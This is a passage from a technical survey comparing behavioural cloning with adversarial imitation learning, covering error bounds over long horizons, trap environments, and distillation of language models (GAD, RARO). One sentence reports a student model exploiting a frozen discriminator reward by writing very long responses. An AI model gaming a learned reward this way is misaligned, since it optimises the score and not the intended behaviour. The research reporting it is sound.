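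Their Theorem 1 states the cloning bound as 2√2 R√ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence that cloning minimises. The example doesn't quite prove that this form is tight, although they present it as proof. Here ε is about 0.00011, which gives a bound of 295, but the gap in this example cannot exceed 200. The excess grows with the horizon. The example matches a bound proportional to ε/(1 − γ)², without the square root. Foster and colleagues question whether long horizons must hurt cloning with the logarithmic loss at all.

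### Three demonstrations at three horizons

Xu and colleagues ran their experiment with three demonstrations at three discount factors, and measured each learned policy's discounted value as a share of the expert's. The expert's value rises with the horizon, so this share should stay roughly constant if the gap between the two values grows linearly with the horizon, and fall if the gap grows faster.

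| Task | Method | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Cloning | 38% | 27% | 13% |
| HalfCheetah | GAIL | 18% | 49% | 81% |
| Hopper | Cloning | 99% | 56% | 18% |
| Hopper | GAIL | 95% | 95% | 98% |
| Walker | Cloning | 105% | 71% | 32% |
| Walker | GAIL | 99% | 98% | 92% |

As the horizon grows, cloning's share of the expert's value falls on every task. GAIL's share stays nearly level on Hopper and Walker and rises on HalfCheetah, where cloning did better at the shortest horizon. This pattern fits the theory, but the experiment can't determine the exponent that describes how the gap to the expert grows with the horizon. It has only three horizons and three training runs per entry, and a gap that is already most of the expert's value can't grow much more. Cloning's usual loss also ignores γ, so the fall in cloning's share mainly shows that cloned policies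 do worse late in an episode than early in it.

Matching occupancy measures did not guarantee success either. At γ = 0.999, the Wasserstein version of GAIL reached only 53 per cent of the expert's value on Hopper and 50 per cent on Walker. Updated versions of Abbeel and Ng's method and Syed and Schapire's method had negative values on HalfCheetah at every discount factor.

### What cloning loses with N demonstrations

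The bounds so far start from a given error and don't determine how many demonstrations are needed to reach it. Rajaraman and colleagues answer that question for a finite set S of states, an episode of H steps and a deterministic expert. They let the expert's policy differ from step to step, so the expert's action in a state at step 3 gives no information about its action in the same state at step 4.

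A cloned policy then errs only in states that no demonstration reached at that step. If the expert is in some state with probability p, all N demonstrations miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Its expected contribution to the error is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than 4/(9N). Adding up the states gives an error of at most 4|S|/(9N) per step, where |S| is the number of states. Ross and Bagnell's bound turns this into a value gap of order

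min{H, |S|H²/N}.

With 20 states and 1,000 steps, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10, or 1 per cent of the maximum value, requires about 890,000 demonstrations. If the expert chooses actions at random, the bound grows by a factor of log N.

No other method that works from recordings alone can do better in the worst case by more than a constant factor. Rajaraman and colleagues prove this with an environment that contains one bad state, which gives no reward and has no exit. In every other state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and draws the next state afresh from a fixed distribution, while any other action leads to the bad state. All but one of the good states have probability 1/(N + 1). This value of p maximises p(1 − p)ᴺ, making each of these states common enough to matter but still missing from the N demonstrations about a third of the time. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning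 via Replay Estimation* (2022) explains that in a missed state the learner has to guess, because it doesn't know which action the expert would take or what any action does. If it guesses wrong, it earns no reward for the rest of the episode.

Ross and Bagnell's example assumes a learner that errs with probability ε, so it does not establish such a limit. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) points out that one demonstration is enough to match the expert's performance in that environment.

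The limit still holds even if the learner can query the expert while acting, as in DAgger. The learner gains no information from queries in the bad state, so it learns most by following the expert's advice at every step, which yields the same data as N ordinary demonstrations.

Knowing the transition probabilities does help. For that case Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm called MIMIC-MD. It copies the expert wherever half of the demonstrations show the action, and uses the other half to match how often the expert visits each state-action pair after straying outside the states that the first half covers. Its gap is of order

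min{H√(|S|/N), |S|H^(3/2)/N}.

For 20 states, 1,000 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, this bound is about 45, ignoring constants, while the bound for behavioural cloning still allows losing almost all of the reward. With one demonstration, both bounds exceed the largest possible loss.

### Why linear growth is not the explanation

The standard analysis of adversarial imitation has the same limitation. It uses the same triangle inequality as the bounds for the neural network distance, so a learner that matches the recordings as closely as possible is at most twice the estimation error away from the expert. With N demonstrations that error is of order √(|S|/N) at each step, and over H steps the value gap is of order

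min{H, H√(|S|/N)}.

This bound is linear in H. But if N is smaller than the number of states, the second term is larger than H. No policy can lose more than H, so the bound then holds for every policy.

In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) tried to explain results that this bound cannot. They compared cloning with TV-AIL, an adversarial method similar to GAIL that minimises total variation instead of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They gave each method one demonstration on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and varied the episode length. The value gaps below are averaged over five runs, and a negative gap means that the learner outscored the expert.

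| Horizon | Expert's value | Cloning's gap | TV-AIL's gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 222 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 1,534 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 3,202 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,497 | 6,241 | −32 |

Behavioural cloning did as well as TV-AIL over 100 steps, but over 2,000 steps it lost 96 per cent of the expert's value. TV-AIL's gap to the expert did not grow with the number of steps. More demonstrations helped cloning only slowly. With ten, its gap at 1,000 steps was still 1,397, compared with 7 for TV-AIL.

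### Environments with a trap

In Hopper, a bad enough action topples the robot, the episode ends and the robot earns nothing more. Xu and colleagues turn this feature into a class of environments with "reachable bad absorbing states", where absorbing means that no action leads out. The conditions are:

- Every state is either good or bad. In a good state the expert's action pays 1 and all others pay 0. Bad states pay nothing.
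- The expert's action always leads to a good state, and from any good state it can lead to every good state.
- Any other action in a good state leads to a bad state.
- Nothing leads from a bad state back to a good one.

The environment behind Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound belongs to this class. An adversarial method that is given the environment's transition probabilities can therefore do extremely well in a setting where every method that learns from recordings alone fails.

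TV-AIL chooses the policy that minimises

Σₕ Σ |ρₕ(s, a) − ρ̂ₕ(s, a)|,

where ρₕ is the learner's distribution over state-action pairs at step h, ρ̂ₕ is the share of demonstrations in each pair at that step, and the inner sum runs over all pairs. The learner knows the transition probabilities, so it can calculate ρₕ for any policy without running it. Theorem 4 of the 2022 paper states that in these environments the expected value gap is at most a constant times

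min{1, √(|S|/N)}.

A learner with a single demonstration loses at most about one step's reward, regardless of the horizon.

### An action that no demonstration shows

The paper's smallest example has two steps and three states, which we can picture as a left lane, a right lane and a ditch. The car starts in each lane with probability one half. Steering, the expert's action, earns a reward of 1 and puts the car in either lane with equal probability, whereas letting go of the wheel puts it in the ditch for good. In the first of two demonstrations, the car is in the left lane at both steps. In the second, it starts in the left lane and moves to the right lane. Neither demonstration shows the car in the right lane at step 1.

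Cloning copies the expert's action in the states the demonstrations cover. It has no data for the right lane at step 1, so it picks each action there with probability one half. The car starts there half the time, which makes the chance of a mistake 0.25. A mistake loses both rewards, so cloning's expected loss is 0.5.

Let β be the probability that TV-AIL steers in that lane. At step 1, the demonstrations contain nothing from the right lane, so that lane adds 0.5 to the loss whatever the car does there. The left lane adds another 0.5, because the car starts there half the time and the demonstrations always do. The loss at step 1 is therefore 1 for every β.

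The loss at step 2 does depend on β. The learner is in each lane with probability 0.25(1 + β) and in the ditch with probability 0.5(1 − β). In the demonstrations, half of the cars are in each lane and none are in the ditch.

| β | Loss at step 1 | Loss at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 2 − β, which is smallest at β = 1, so the best policy always steers in the lane that no demonstration covered, and its value gap is zero. Cloning cannot learn this because its loss treats each step separately, so a car being in the ditch at step 2 does not affect the score of the action that put it there. The best policy still has a measured distance of 1 from the demonstrations, all of it due to sampling error in the starting lane.

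The result still holds without the second demonstration. With only the first, the loss at step 2 becomes 1 + 0.5(1 − β), and β = 1 is still the unique minimum. But no demonstration shows the right lane at step 2 either, and since the episode ends there, no later step can reveal the correct action. If the learner lets go of the wheel there, it loses 0.5 on average, whereas cloning from the same demonstration would lose 0.69.

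### Working backwards through an episode

The general proof follows the same pattern, working backwards from near the end of the episode. Xu and colleagues call it a stage-coupled analysis because the policy at one step changes the losses at all later steps.

Suppose the learner already acts like the expert at every step after h, except perhaps the last. In a good state that the demonstrations include at step h, the expert's action gives a loss at that step at least as low as any other action. If the demonstrations don't include the state at that step, all actions give the same loss there. The losses at later steps distinguish the actions, because a wrong action moves probability into a bad state, where the demonstrations have none, and this mismatch adds to the loss at each later step.

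Returning this probability to the good states always removes the mismatch in the bad state. If all of it went to good states that the learner already visits more often than the demonstrations do, it would create an equally large mismatch there. The second condition on the environment prevents this because the expert's action can lead to every good state. Some of the probability therefore goes to states that the learner visits less often than the demonstrations do, and the total loss strictly falls. This makes the expert's action the only optimal choice, even if one demonstration poorly represents how often the expert visits each good state.

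No later loss depends on the action taken at the last step, so the learner can choose any action there in a state missing from the demonstrations. The reward at that step is at most 1, which explains the 1 in the bound. The other term, √(|S|/N), is the estimation error for one step instead of H. Xu and colleagues suggest either adding one more step to the matching loss or using a policy learned by behavioural cloning for the last step. The second option gives a gap of order min{1, |S|/N}.

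### The constructed environment

To test the theorem, Xu and colleagues built an environment with 19 good states, one bad state and two actions. They ran it for 1,000 steps, 20 times for each number of demonstrations. The expert's value is 1,000.

| Demonstrations | Cloning's gap | TV-AIL's gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 998.87 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 998.57 | 0.64 |
| 7 | 998.12 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 997.60 | 0.55 |

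With one demonstration, TV-AIL's gap was 0.69 at 100 steps and 0.71 at 2,000. At 1,000 steps, GAIL lost 0.95, Abbeel and Ng's method lost 0.58, and Syed and Schapire's lost 0.81, so TV-AIL's result is not due to its use of total variation. GAIL's loss is almost exactly 18/19, the loss from taking the wrong action at the last step in all 18 good states that the demonstration missed.

The error in the estimated occupancy measures, summed over the 1,000 steps, was 1,894.74. The standard analysis bounds the gap at twice this error, about 3,789, although no policy can lose more than 1,000. The actual gap was 0.71, so the estimation error matters little for the policy in such an environment.

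Cloning fails almost completely here, with a reported gap of 999, because it learns a separate policy for each step, which the theory assumes and practical cloning seldom does. At each step, one demonstration shows the expert's action in only one of the 19 good states, and the learner guesses between two actions in the other 18. It therefore errs with probability 0.47 per step and earns about 1.1 before it falls into the trap, which reproduces the reported gap. But the expert in this environment takes the same action at every step, so a cloning learner that used one policy for all steps could pool the whole recording. It would almost certainly recover the expert exactly from the same demonstration, since the chance that 1,000 steps would miss any given good state is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴. The Hopper results are better evidence for a practical difference, since a robot with continuous states almost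 never returns to exactly the same one.

### Approximate solutions

Theorem 4 assumes that training reaches the exact minimum of the loss. If training stops with a loss ε above the minimum, both terms of the bound increase by 8ε/c, where c measures how reliably the learner keeps reaching good states. If the learner takes the expert's action in a good state at one step, it has some probability of being in a particular good state at a later step. The constant c is the smallest such probability over all choices of states and steps.

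A policy that makes frequent mistakes has a very small c. If it errs with probability 0.01 at every step, fewer than one run in 20,000 avoids the trap for 1,000 steps, and the guarantee is useless unless ε is even smaller than c. In the constructed environment, the ratio ε/c was about 0.44 at 1,000 steps, which adds 3.5 to the bound, still far below 1,000.

Reaching that ratio took great precision, however. With 19 good states, c cannot exceed 1/19, so ε was at most about 0.023. The minimum loss is about 1,895, so training came within roughly one part in 80,000 of the optimum. The algorithm could do this because it used the known transition probabilities to solve for the best policy exactly in each round. A neural network learning from noisy samples is not guaranteed to reach the same precision, and Xu and colleagues leave open why gradient-based training finds such good solutions.

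### How far the explanation reaches

The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, treated separately, so it does not cover how a neural network extends what it has learned to similar states. It also requires a deterministic expert. According to Xu and colleagues, if the reward depends only on the state, the argument extends to experts who choose at random among several safe actions. The theorem needs some relaxation of this kind to apply to Hopper, because the robot stays upright after many small departures from the expert's action.

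The most important assumption is that the learner knows the transitions. In the car example, this lets the adversarial learner work out that letting go of the wheel leads to the ditch, while the cloning learner doesn't have this information. Part of the advantage therefore comes from knowing the environment, and the comparison doesn't separate this from the effect of matching occupancy measures. GAIL isn't given the transitions, so it has to drive into the ditch to learn where letting go leads. According to the 2022 paper, its results should carry over if the learner estimates its own occupancy measure accurately enough from its own runs, but the theorem doesn't count those runs.

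Adversarial imitation succeeds on some tasks that have no trap. HalfCheetah episodes, for example, run to their full length even if the robot lands on its back. A fall may act as a partial trap if the robot seldom gets up again, but the theorem requires a trap with no exit. The theorem also requires actions to affect later states. If every state leads only to itself, later steps provide no information about earlier choices, and TV-AIL's gap can grow with the horizon.

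## When behavioural cloning does as well or better

In an environment with a trap, a wrong action changes every later state, so a learner that matches occupancy measures can detect the mistake. When actions have no effect on later states, those states don't reveal mistakes, and matching can do worse than behavioural cloning. Xu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization of Adversarial Imitation Learning and Beyond*, proved that adversarial imitation needs more demonstrations than cloning in some environments. They attribute this to matching being a weak criterion that can allow wrong actions even in states the demonstrations cover.

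### Wrong actions in demonstrated states

A small example from the 2022 paper by Xu and colleagues shows how this happens. It has two states, which are like two roads that never meet. A car starts on each road with probability one half, and the episode lasts one step. On both roads, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and any other action earns 0. The learner has ten demonstrations, four from the left road and six from the right. Cloning copies the expert's action on both roads, so it earns the same reward as the expert.

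Now let the learner minimise the total variation loss instead. Suppose it takes the expert's action with probability p on the left road and always takes it on the right. The loss is

|0.5p − 0.4| + 0.5(1 − p) + |0.5 − 0.6|,

which equals 0.2 for every p between 0.8 and 1. The learner starts on the left road in half of its episodes, but only four in ten demonstrations start there. The surplus of 0.1 counts as a mismatch whichever action the learner takes, so it can spend the surplus on wrong actions at no cost to the loss. At p = 0.8 it loses 0.1 of the reward.

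The expert's own policy is also among the minimisers, so the failure depends on how the algorithm breaks ties. It also depends on which distance is used. The squared Euclidean distance has a single minimum at p = 0.9, so the mistake is unavoidable. The Jensen–Shannon divergence falls from 0.037 at p = 0.8 to 0.005 at p = 1, so an ideal version of GAIL would copy the expert here. If a road is missing from the demonstrations, neither these distances nor cloning can identify the right action.

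Over a longer episode the car stays on its road and the same error recurs at every step. Xu and colleagues prove that if the algorithm picks at random among the minimisers, its gap in the worst such environment is of order

min{H, H√(|S|/N)}.

This matches the general upper bound for total-variation matching, so that bound cannot be improved without assumptions about the environment. For 20 equally likely roads, 1,000 steps and 10,000 demonstrations, the worst minimiser loses about 17 units of reward and a random one about half as much. Cloning almost certainly loses nothing, because every road will appear in the demonstrations. Even when some roads are rare, its gap is only of order |S|H/N, because a mistake loses at most the reward for that step.

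Xu and colleagues expect this failure to be rare in practice because few tasks have isolated states. But the argument applies whenever actions don't affect later states. Sorting a stream of unrelated parcels meets this condition, and cloning is the natural method for it.

### Where the bounds cross

Cloning can also overtake matching in the trap environments if there is enough data. Its gap there is of order |S|H²/N, while TV-AIL's is of order √(|S|/N) once N exceeds |S|. Cloning's bound starts higher but falls faster, and the two are equal when

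N = |S|H⁴.

For 20 states and 1,000 steps, the two bounds cross at 2 × 10¹³ demonstrations. Both then equal 1/H², a millionth of one step's reward, so the crossing has no practical importance. With 10 steps, they cross at 200,000 demonstrations and a gap of 0.01. These figures ignore constants, and the crossing disappears if TV-AIL uses behavioural cloning for the last step, which reduces its gap to order |S|/N.

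The worst-case bounds over all environments cross at far fewer demonstrations. They are |S|H²/N for behavioural cloning and H√(|S|/N) for matching, so they are equal at N = |S|H², which is 20 million demonstrations for the same task.

### Copying where possible and matching elsewhere

MIMIC-MD, the algorithm of Rajaraman and colleagues for known transitions, avoids the mistake on the two roads by copying recorded actions and using matching only for the rest. This also gives it a better estimate of the expert's occupancy measure. Counting demonstrations gives an estimate of 40 per cent for the expert's time on the left road, but a learner that knows the starting probabilities can calculate the correct figure of 50 per cent.

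In longer tasks, the learner can calculate the expert's visits exactly on trajectories that stay within the states where it copies the expert, so sampling error affects only the trajectories that leave them. An expert trajectory does so with probability at most of order q = |S|H/N. Sampling error in a frequency f is about √(f/N), so for |S| frequencies that add up to q, the errors add up to at most √(|S|q/N). Over H steps this gives

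H√(|S|q/N) = |S|H^(3/2)/N.

Ordinary matching estimates frequencies that add up to 1 at each step, so its error shrinks only as 1/√N. The table gives the worst-case bounds for 20 states and 1,000 steps, again without constants.

| Demonstrations | Cloning | Ordinary matching | MIMIC-MD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 (the maximum) | 45 | 45 |
| 1 million | 20 | 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 100 million | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.006 |

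Rajaraman and colleagues conjectured that ordinary matching could not reach MIMIC-MD's rate, because the learned policy may choose a different action from the expert's even in states where the demonstrations include the expert's action. Xu and colleagues later found a worst case that confirms the conjecture for total variation.

*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* proves that with three or more states, no method can guarantee a gap below order H^(3/2)/N, even if it knows the transitions. The paper also proves that MIMIC-MD is computationally efficient, although its optimisation problem involves polynomials of degree H. If the expert is optimal for the true reward, a learner can sometimes do better. For three states and a reward given only at the end, another algorithm in the paper has a gap of order 1/N, whatever the horizon.

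### Counting mistakes by trajectory

The quadratic bound for cloning assumes a separate policy for every step. Practical cloning nearly always trains one network for all steps, and Foster and colleagues show that this changes the result. They consider cloning with the logarithmic loss over a finite class Π of policies and assume that the class contains the expert's policy, a condition called realisability. Let R be the largest total reward an episode can pay. For a deterministic expert and n demonstrations, the value gap is then at most

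8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The horizon matters only if it affects R or the size of the policy class.

The older analysis first bounds the average rate of disagreement per step, then multiplies by the horizon and the largest total reward to account for lasting damage. Both stages can be tight, but not for the same learner. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, with a reward of up to 1 per step. If a learner disagrees with the expert at every step in 1 per cent of episodes, its disagreement rate is 0.01, and the older bound on its average loss is 0.01 × 100² = 100, the entire available reward. If another learner disagrees only once in 1 per cent of episodes, its rate is 0.0001 and the bound is 1. Neither learner can lose more than 1 on average, because both follow the expert throughout the other 99 per cent of episodes.

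Foster and colleagues therefore work with the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. Their proof has three steps:

1. The value gap is at most R times this probability, since an episode without disagreement loses nothing.
2. The probability is the same whether the expert or the learner controls the episode, because both follow the same path until they first disagree. The analysis can therefore move from the expert's states to the learner's without picking up a factor of H.
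3. The probability is at most four times the squared Hellinger distance between the two trajectory distributions, Σ(√P − √Q)². Minimising the logarithmic loss is maximum likelihood estimation of the trajectory distribution, which keeps this distance below 2 log(|Π|/δ)/n.

With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |A|^|S| deterministic policies that use the same rule at every step, which Foster and colleagues call parameter sharing. The logarithm of that number is |S| log |A|, and it is H times as large if each of the H steps has its own rule. The table shows how the bound grows with the horizon when the number of states and actions stays fixed.

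| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | No growth | H |
| Reward of up to 1 per step | H | H² |

For 20 states, two actions, 1,000 steps and 95 per cent confidence, the formula guarantees a gap of at most 10 with about 14,000 demonstrations if the policy uses the same rule at every step, and with about 11 million if each step has its own rule. Sharing one rule also reduces the number of demonstrations behavioural cloning needs to catch up with TV-AIL in the trap environments, from |S|H⁴ to |S|H², or 20 million. That comparison is a little unfair to TV-AIL, which could also share its policy across steps.

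No method can improve on the linear growth in general. Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which every method has a gap of at least order H/n for some reward and expert.

### Experts who choose at random

If the expert's choices are random, agreement with the expert is no longer all or nothing, and the bound becomes, up to constants,

√(σ² log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R log(n) log(|Π|/δ)/n.

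The variance σ² measures how much the expert's random choices affect its return. It is the squared difference between the value of the chosen action and the expert's average value in that state, averaged over the expert's behaviour and summed over all steps.

Suppose the expert tosses a coin at each of 1,000 steps to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 0. Then σ² is 250. If a single toss at the start decides the reward for all 1,000 steps, σ² is 250,000. With 100 demonstrations, σ/√n is about 1.6 in the first case and 50 in the second. It is larger in the second case because each toss affects all 1,000 steps and the demonstrations contain only 100 tosses, compared with 100,000 in the first.

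In the worst case σ is of order H, so learning anything useful takes about H² demonstrations even with a shared policy. Foster and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable. If no single action can change the expected total reward by more than a constant, σ² is at most of order H and the number of demonstrations needed grows only linearly in H.

Rajaraman and colleagues' bound for stochastic experts falls almost as fast as 1/N, but it applies to the gap averaged over many sets of demonstrations. If the return depends on one random choice by the expert, a learner that estimates from demonstrations how likely the expert is to take the rewarded action will guess too high as often as too low. The resulting gains and losses cancel on average, but not in any single run.

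### A learner who can ask and a learner who can only practise

Foster and colleagues conclude that, without further assumptions on the policy class, online imitation learning cannot improve on cloning. In their online setting, the learner runs its policy and receives the expert's action in each state it reaches, as in DAgger. GAIL also runs its policy but receives no further expert actions, so their conclusion does not cover it. They describe results for learners that know the transitions, or can only interact with the environment, as complementary to their own. The H/n lower bound does apply to adversarial methods, because it holds even when the learner knows the transitions. It is a worst-case bound, so much better results remain possible in environments with a trap.

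Querying the expert can still help in particular tasks. In one construction, the expert's behaviour at the first step is very complicated, but the correction needed at the second step is simple. Cloning has to learn the complicated first step, while DAgger can get that step wrong and learn the correction. In another, the expert's action in a state it never visits would reveal which of two policies it follows, so only a learner that deliberately goes to that state and queries the expert there can benefit.

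When comparing behavioural cloning with adversarial methods, the policy class's absolute size matters less than its size relative to the reward class. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* puts results from several papers on a common scale, with total reward at most 1. To bring the gap below ε, cloning a deterministic expert takes about log |Π|/ε demonstrations, where Π is the policy class. OPT-AIL, an adversarial method from 2024, takes about log |C|/ε², where C is the class of candidate rewards.

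In a maze, the reward may be 1 for reaching one of several possible exits, while the policy must encode a route from every square. Suppose log |C| is 10 and log |Π| is 10,000. For a gap of 0.01, the formulas give 100,000 demonstrations for the adversarial method and a million for cloning. For a gap of 0.0001, they give a billion for the adversarial method and 100 million for cloning. The two methods need the same number at ε = 0.001, the ratio of the two logarithms. If the expert chooses at random, cloning loses its faster rate, and the method with the simpler class needs fewer demonstrations at every accuracy. The adversarial method must also interact with the environment, which these counts don't include.

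### When the policy class does not contain the expert

Realisability is the assumption most likely to fail, since a policy network seldom contains a human driver's exact policy. Foster and colleagues treat this case only briefly. If even the best policy in the class disagrees with a deterministic expert at a fraction ε of steps, cloning that minimises the number of disagreements has a gap of order

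RH(log(|Π|/δ)/n + ε),

and this is tight in general. More demonstrations reduce the first term but not the second. With 1,000 steps, a reward of up to 1 per step and ε = 0.001, the second term alone allows the learner to lose everything.

They also give a bound for the logarithmic loss without the extra factor of H, but it measures the misfit by the chi-squared divergence between whole trajectory distributions. This divergence can grow quickly with the horizon, so the bound can still depend on H. If the best available policy gives the expert's action probability 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps, the divergence is 0.999⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1, or about 1.7, and the bound exceeds the largest possible loss.

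The logarithmic loss is more robust to incomplete training than a count of disagreements with the expert. With a deterministic expert and an exactly realisable class of deterministic policies, minimising that count gives the same horizon-free rate, provided that training brings it to zero. If training stops slightly short, the resulting drop in performance can grow by a factor of H, which does not happen with the logarithmic loss.

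### Experiments with longer episodes

Foster and colleagues tested their predictions by cloning experts at different episode lengths, with rewards rescaled so that the expert scored at most 1. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and the Atari game BeamRider, they used episodes of 50 to 500 steps. As episodes got longer, the gap between the cloned policy and the expert stayed roughly constant on Walker2d and shrank on BeamRider. They suggest that longer episodes helped because each demonstration contained more state-action pairs.

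The gap did grow on a task where a small language model had to close a sequence of brackets in the right order. The weights of the expert network also grew with the length of the sequence, which suggests that longer sequences required a more complicated policy. A simple driving game showed a milder version of both effects. This is consistent with the theory, because a task that gets harder as it gets longer needs a larger policy class.

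These results seem to conflict with the earlier experiment, in which cloning's share of the expert's value on Walker fell from 105 to 32 per cent as the horizon grew, but that learner had only three demonstrations, too few for Foster and colleagues' bound to guarantee anything about a neural network. Foster and colleagues' set-up also favoured cloning, because the learner's network had the same architecture as the expert's and the expert always took its most probable action. They did not train an adversarial method for comparison. Their results do agree with common experience, which *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* (2021) sums up by noting that cloning becomes competitive with enough data.

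### Language models as a test

Text generation is a useful test because its transitions are known exactly. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the next state is the text with that token added. Supervised fine-tuning on an expert's text is behavioural cloning with the logarithmic loss, and the model uses the same parameters at every step.

The result for trap environments does not apply to text generation, even though the transitions are known. The theorem assumes that the expert's action can lead to every good state, whereas adding a token to a text leads to exactly one next state. If a prompt is missing from the demonstrations, so is every text that begins with it, and a matching method that treated each text as a separate state would score all responses to that prompt equally. Any advantage over behavioural cloning on new prompts must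 therefore come from how the policy and discriminator networks generalise.

Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, compared the two approaches directly. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" whose text is available but whose token probabilities are not. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an extra output that gives a whole response y a score D(y). It minimises

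−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response)),

where σ is the logistic function, so it learns to rank the teacher's response above the student's for the same prompt. The student receives its own score as a reward and learns by reinforcement learning. Before this adversarial stage, the student goes through one epoch of supervised fine-tuning while the discriminator trains on the same data.

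The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which supplied responses to 200,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the same responses, and both methods ran for three epochs. GPT-4o scored the results on 500 held-out prompts from the same collection and on three other prompt sets. The last three columns show averages over those three sets.

| Student | Untrained, same source | Fine-tuned, same source | GAD, same source | Untrained, other sets | Fine-tuned, other sets | GAD, other sets |
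|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 46.0 | 46.2 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 48.3 | 48.3 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 49.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 46.6 | 47.4 | 48.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 48.4 | 49.5 |

"Untrained" means before distillation. The teacher itself scored 51.7 on prompts from the same source and averaged 49.8 on the other sets.

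GAD beat fine-tuning in every comparison, by an average of 1.1 points on the same source and 1.6 on the other sets. Human judges also preferred GAD, which won more than half of the comparisons and lost fewer than 30 per cent in almost every pairing. The fine-tuned student reproduced more of the teacher's short phrases but scored lower, which suggests that it copied the teacher's wording more than its quality.

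The size of the advantage is harder to interpret. The largest student scored higher than its teacher on both measures, whereas a perfect imitator would score the same, so GPT-4o's scores partly reflect qualities other than similarity to the teacher. Ye and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its GPT-4o score, which favours a method whose scores fluctuate more during training. GAD also uses more computation for the same number of epochs, because it has to generate responses and train a second network.

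Their ablations show that GAD depends on both cloning and its particular loss. On the 7B student, leaving out the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score to 49.0 on the same source and 47.7 on the other sets, both below plain fine-tuning. Leaving out the student's fine-tuning lowered both scores to 49.7. On the 3B student, replacing the ranking loss with cross-entropy, the classification loss that GAIL uses, gave 47.9 and 46.4, only 0.4 and 0.2 points better than fine-tuning. Most of the gain on this student therefore depended on a change to GAIL's objective.

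The discriminator also had to keep training. When Ye and colleagues froze it and used it as a fixed reward, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps and wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens. A frozen discriminator was trained only on the responses of an earlier student, so it was not trained to penalise the new ones.

This experiment probably favoured the adversarial method in one respect, because a small student is unlikely to be able to represent its teacher's policy, and cloning's horizon-free guarantee is weakest when it can't. But every run used the same 200,000 prompts, so we can't tell from the results whether GAD's advantage would grow with fewer demonstrations, or whether fine-tuning would catch up with more.

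*Escaping the Verifier* (2025) applies adversarial imitation to reasoning. Its method, RARO, trains a model from expert demonstrations with a critic that judges answers relative to the expert's. The paper compares RARO with other methods that work without a checker, and with reinforcement learning that gets a true reward from a program that checks each answer. RARO beat the other methods without a checker on both Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, and general mathematics. It nearly matched reinforcement learning with the checker on Countdown, and its performance scaled similarly on general mathematics. It also did much better than all the baselines at writing poetry, where no program can check the answer.

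Work from 2026 still uses supervised fine-tuning as a baseline and as a starting point. *SODA* (2026), which proposes another way to distil a teacher from its text, calls fine-tuning simple, stable and the de facto baseline for this problem. *TAD* (2026) applies the discriminator to robots that act on images and spoken or written instructions, and trains it on features of the robot's observations. The student is first fine-tuned on a different set of demonstrations, and the discriminator has no separate warm-up. The student may therefore start far from the teacher, so easy separation of the two by the discriminator early on is not evidence that training has gone wrong.

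## How much interaction with an unknown environment is needed

When a language model adds a token, the resulting text is known exactly, but a robot can't calculate where an action will lead. It has to estimate its own occupancy measure by acting in the environment. The theory therefore tracks both the number N of demonstrations and the number K of episodes that the learner runs in the environment without seeing any reward. On HalfCheetah, GAIL used four demonstrations but about 25,000 full episodes of practice.

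Except where noted, the bounds below assume that an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, so a value gap of ε = 0.01 is 1 per cent of the maximum.

### Splitting the value gap

The methods in this section treat imitation as a repeated game. In episode k, a reward learner chooses a reward rₖ, a policy learner responds with a policy πₖ, and the program runs πₖ once. After K episodes it picks one of the K policies at random as its result. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, split the value gap of this result into two errors. Let V(π, r) be the value of policy π under reward r, and let r* be the true reward. Then

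reward error = average over k of { [V(π_E, r*) − V(πₖ, r*)] − [V(π_E, rₖ) − V(πₖ, rₖ)] }

policy error = average over k of { V(π_E, rₖ) − V(πₖ, rₖ) }.

Adding the two cancels every term with rₖ and leaves the true value gap.

Suppose an episode has one step, the expert always steers left, and the true reward is 1 for left and 0 for right. The reward learner starts by assigning a reward of 0.5 to both actions, and the policy learner steers right. The true gap in that episode is 1, but the gap under the chosen reward is 0, so the reward error is 1 and the policy error is 0. The reward learner raises the reward for left and lowers it for right. The policy learner switches to left, and both errors are zero from then on. After 100 episodes, the average gap is 0.01.

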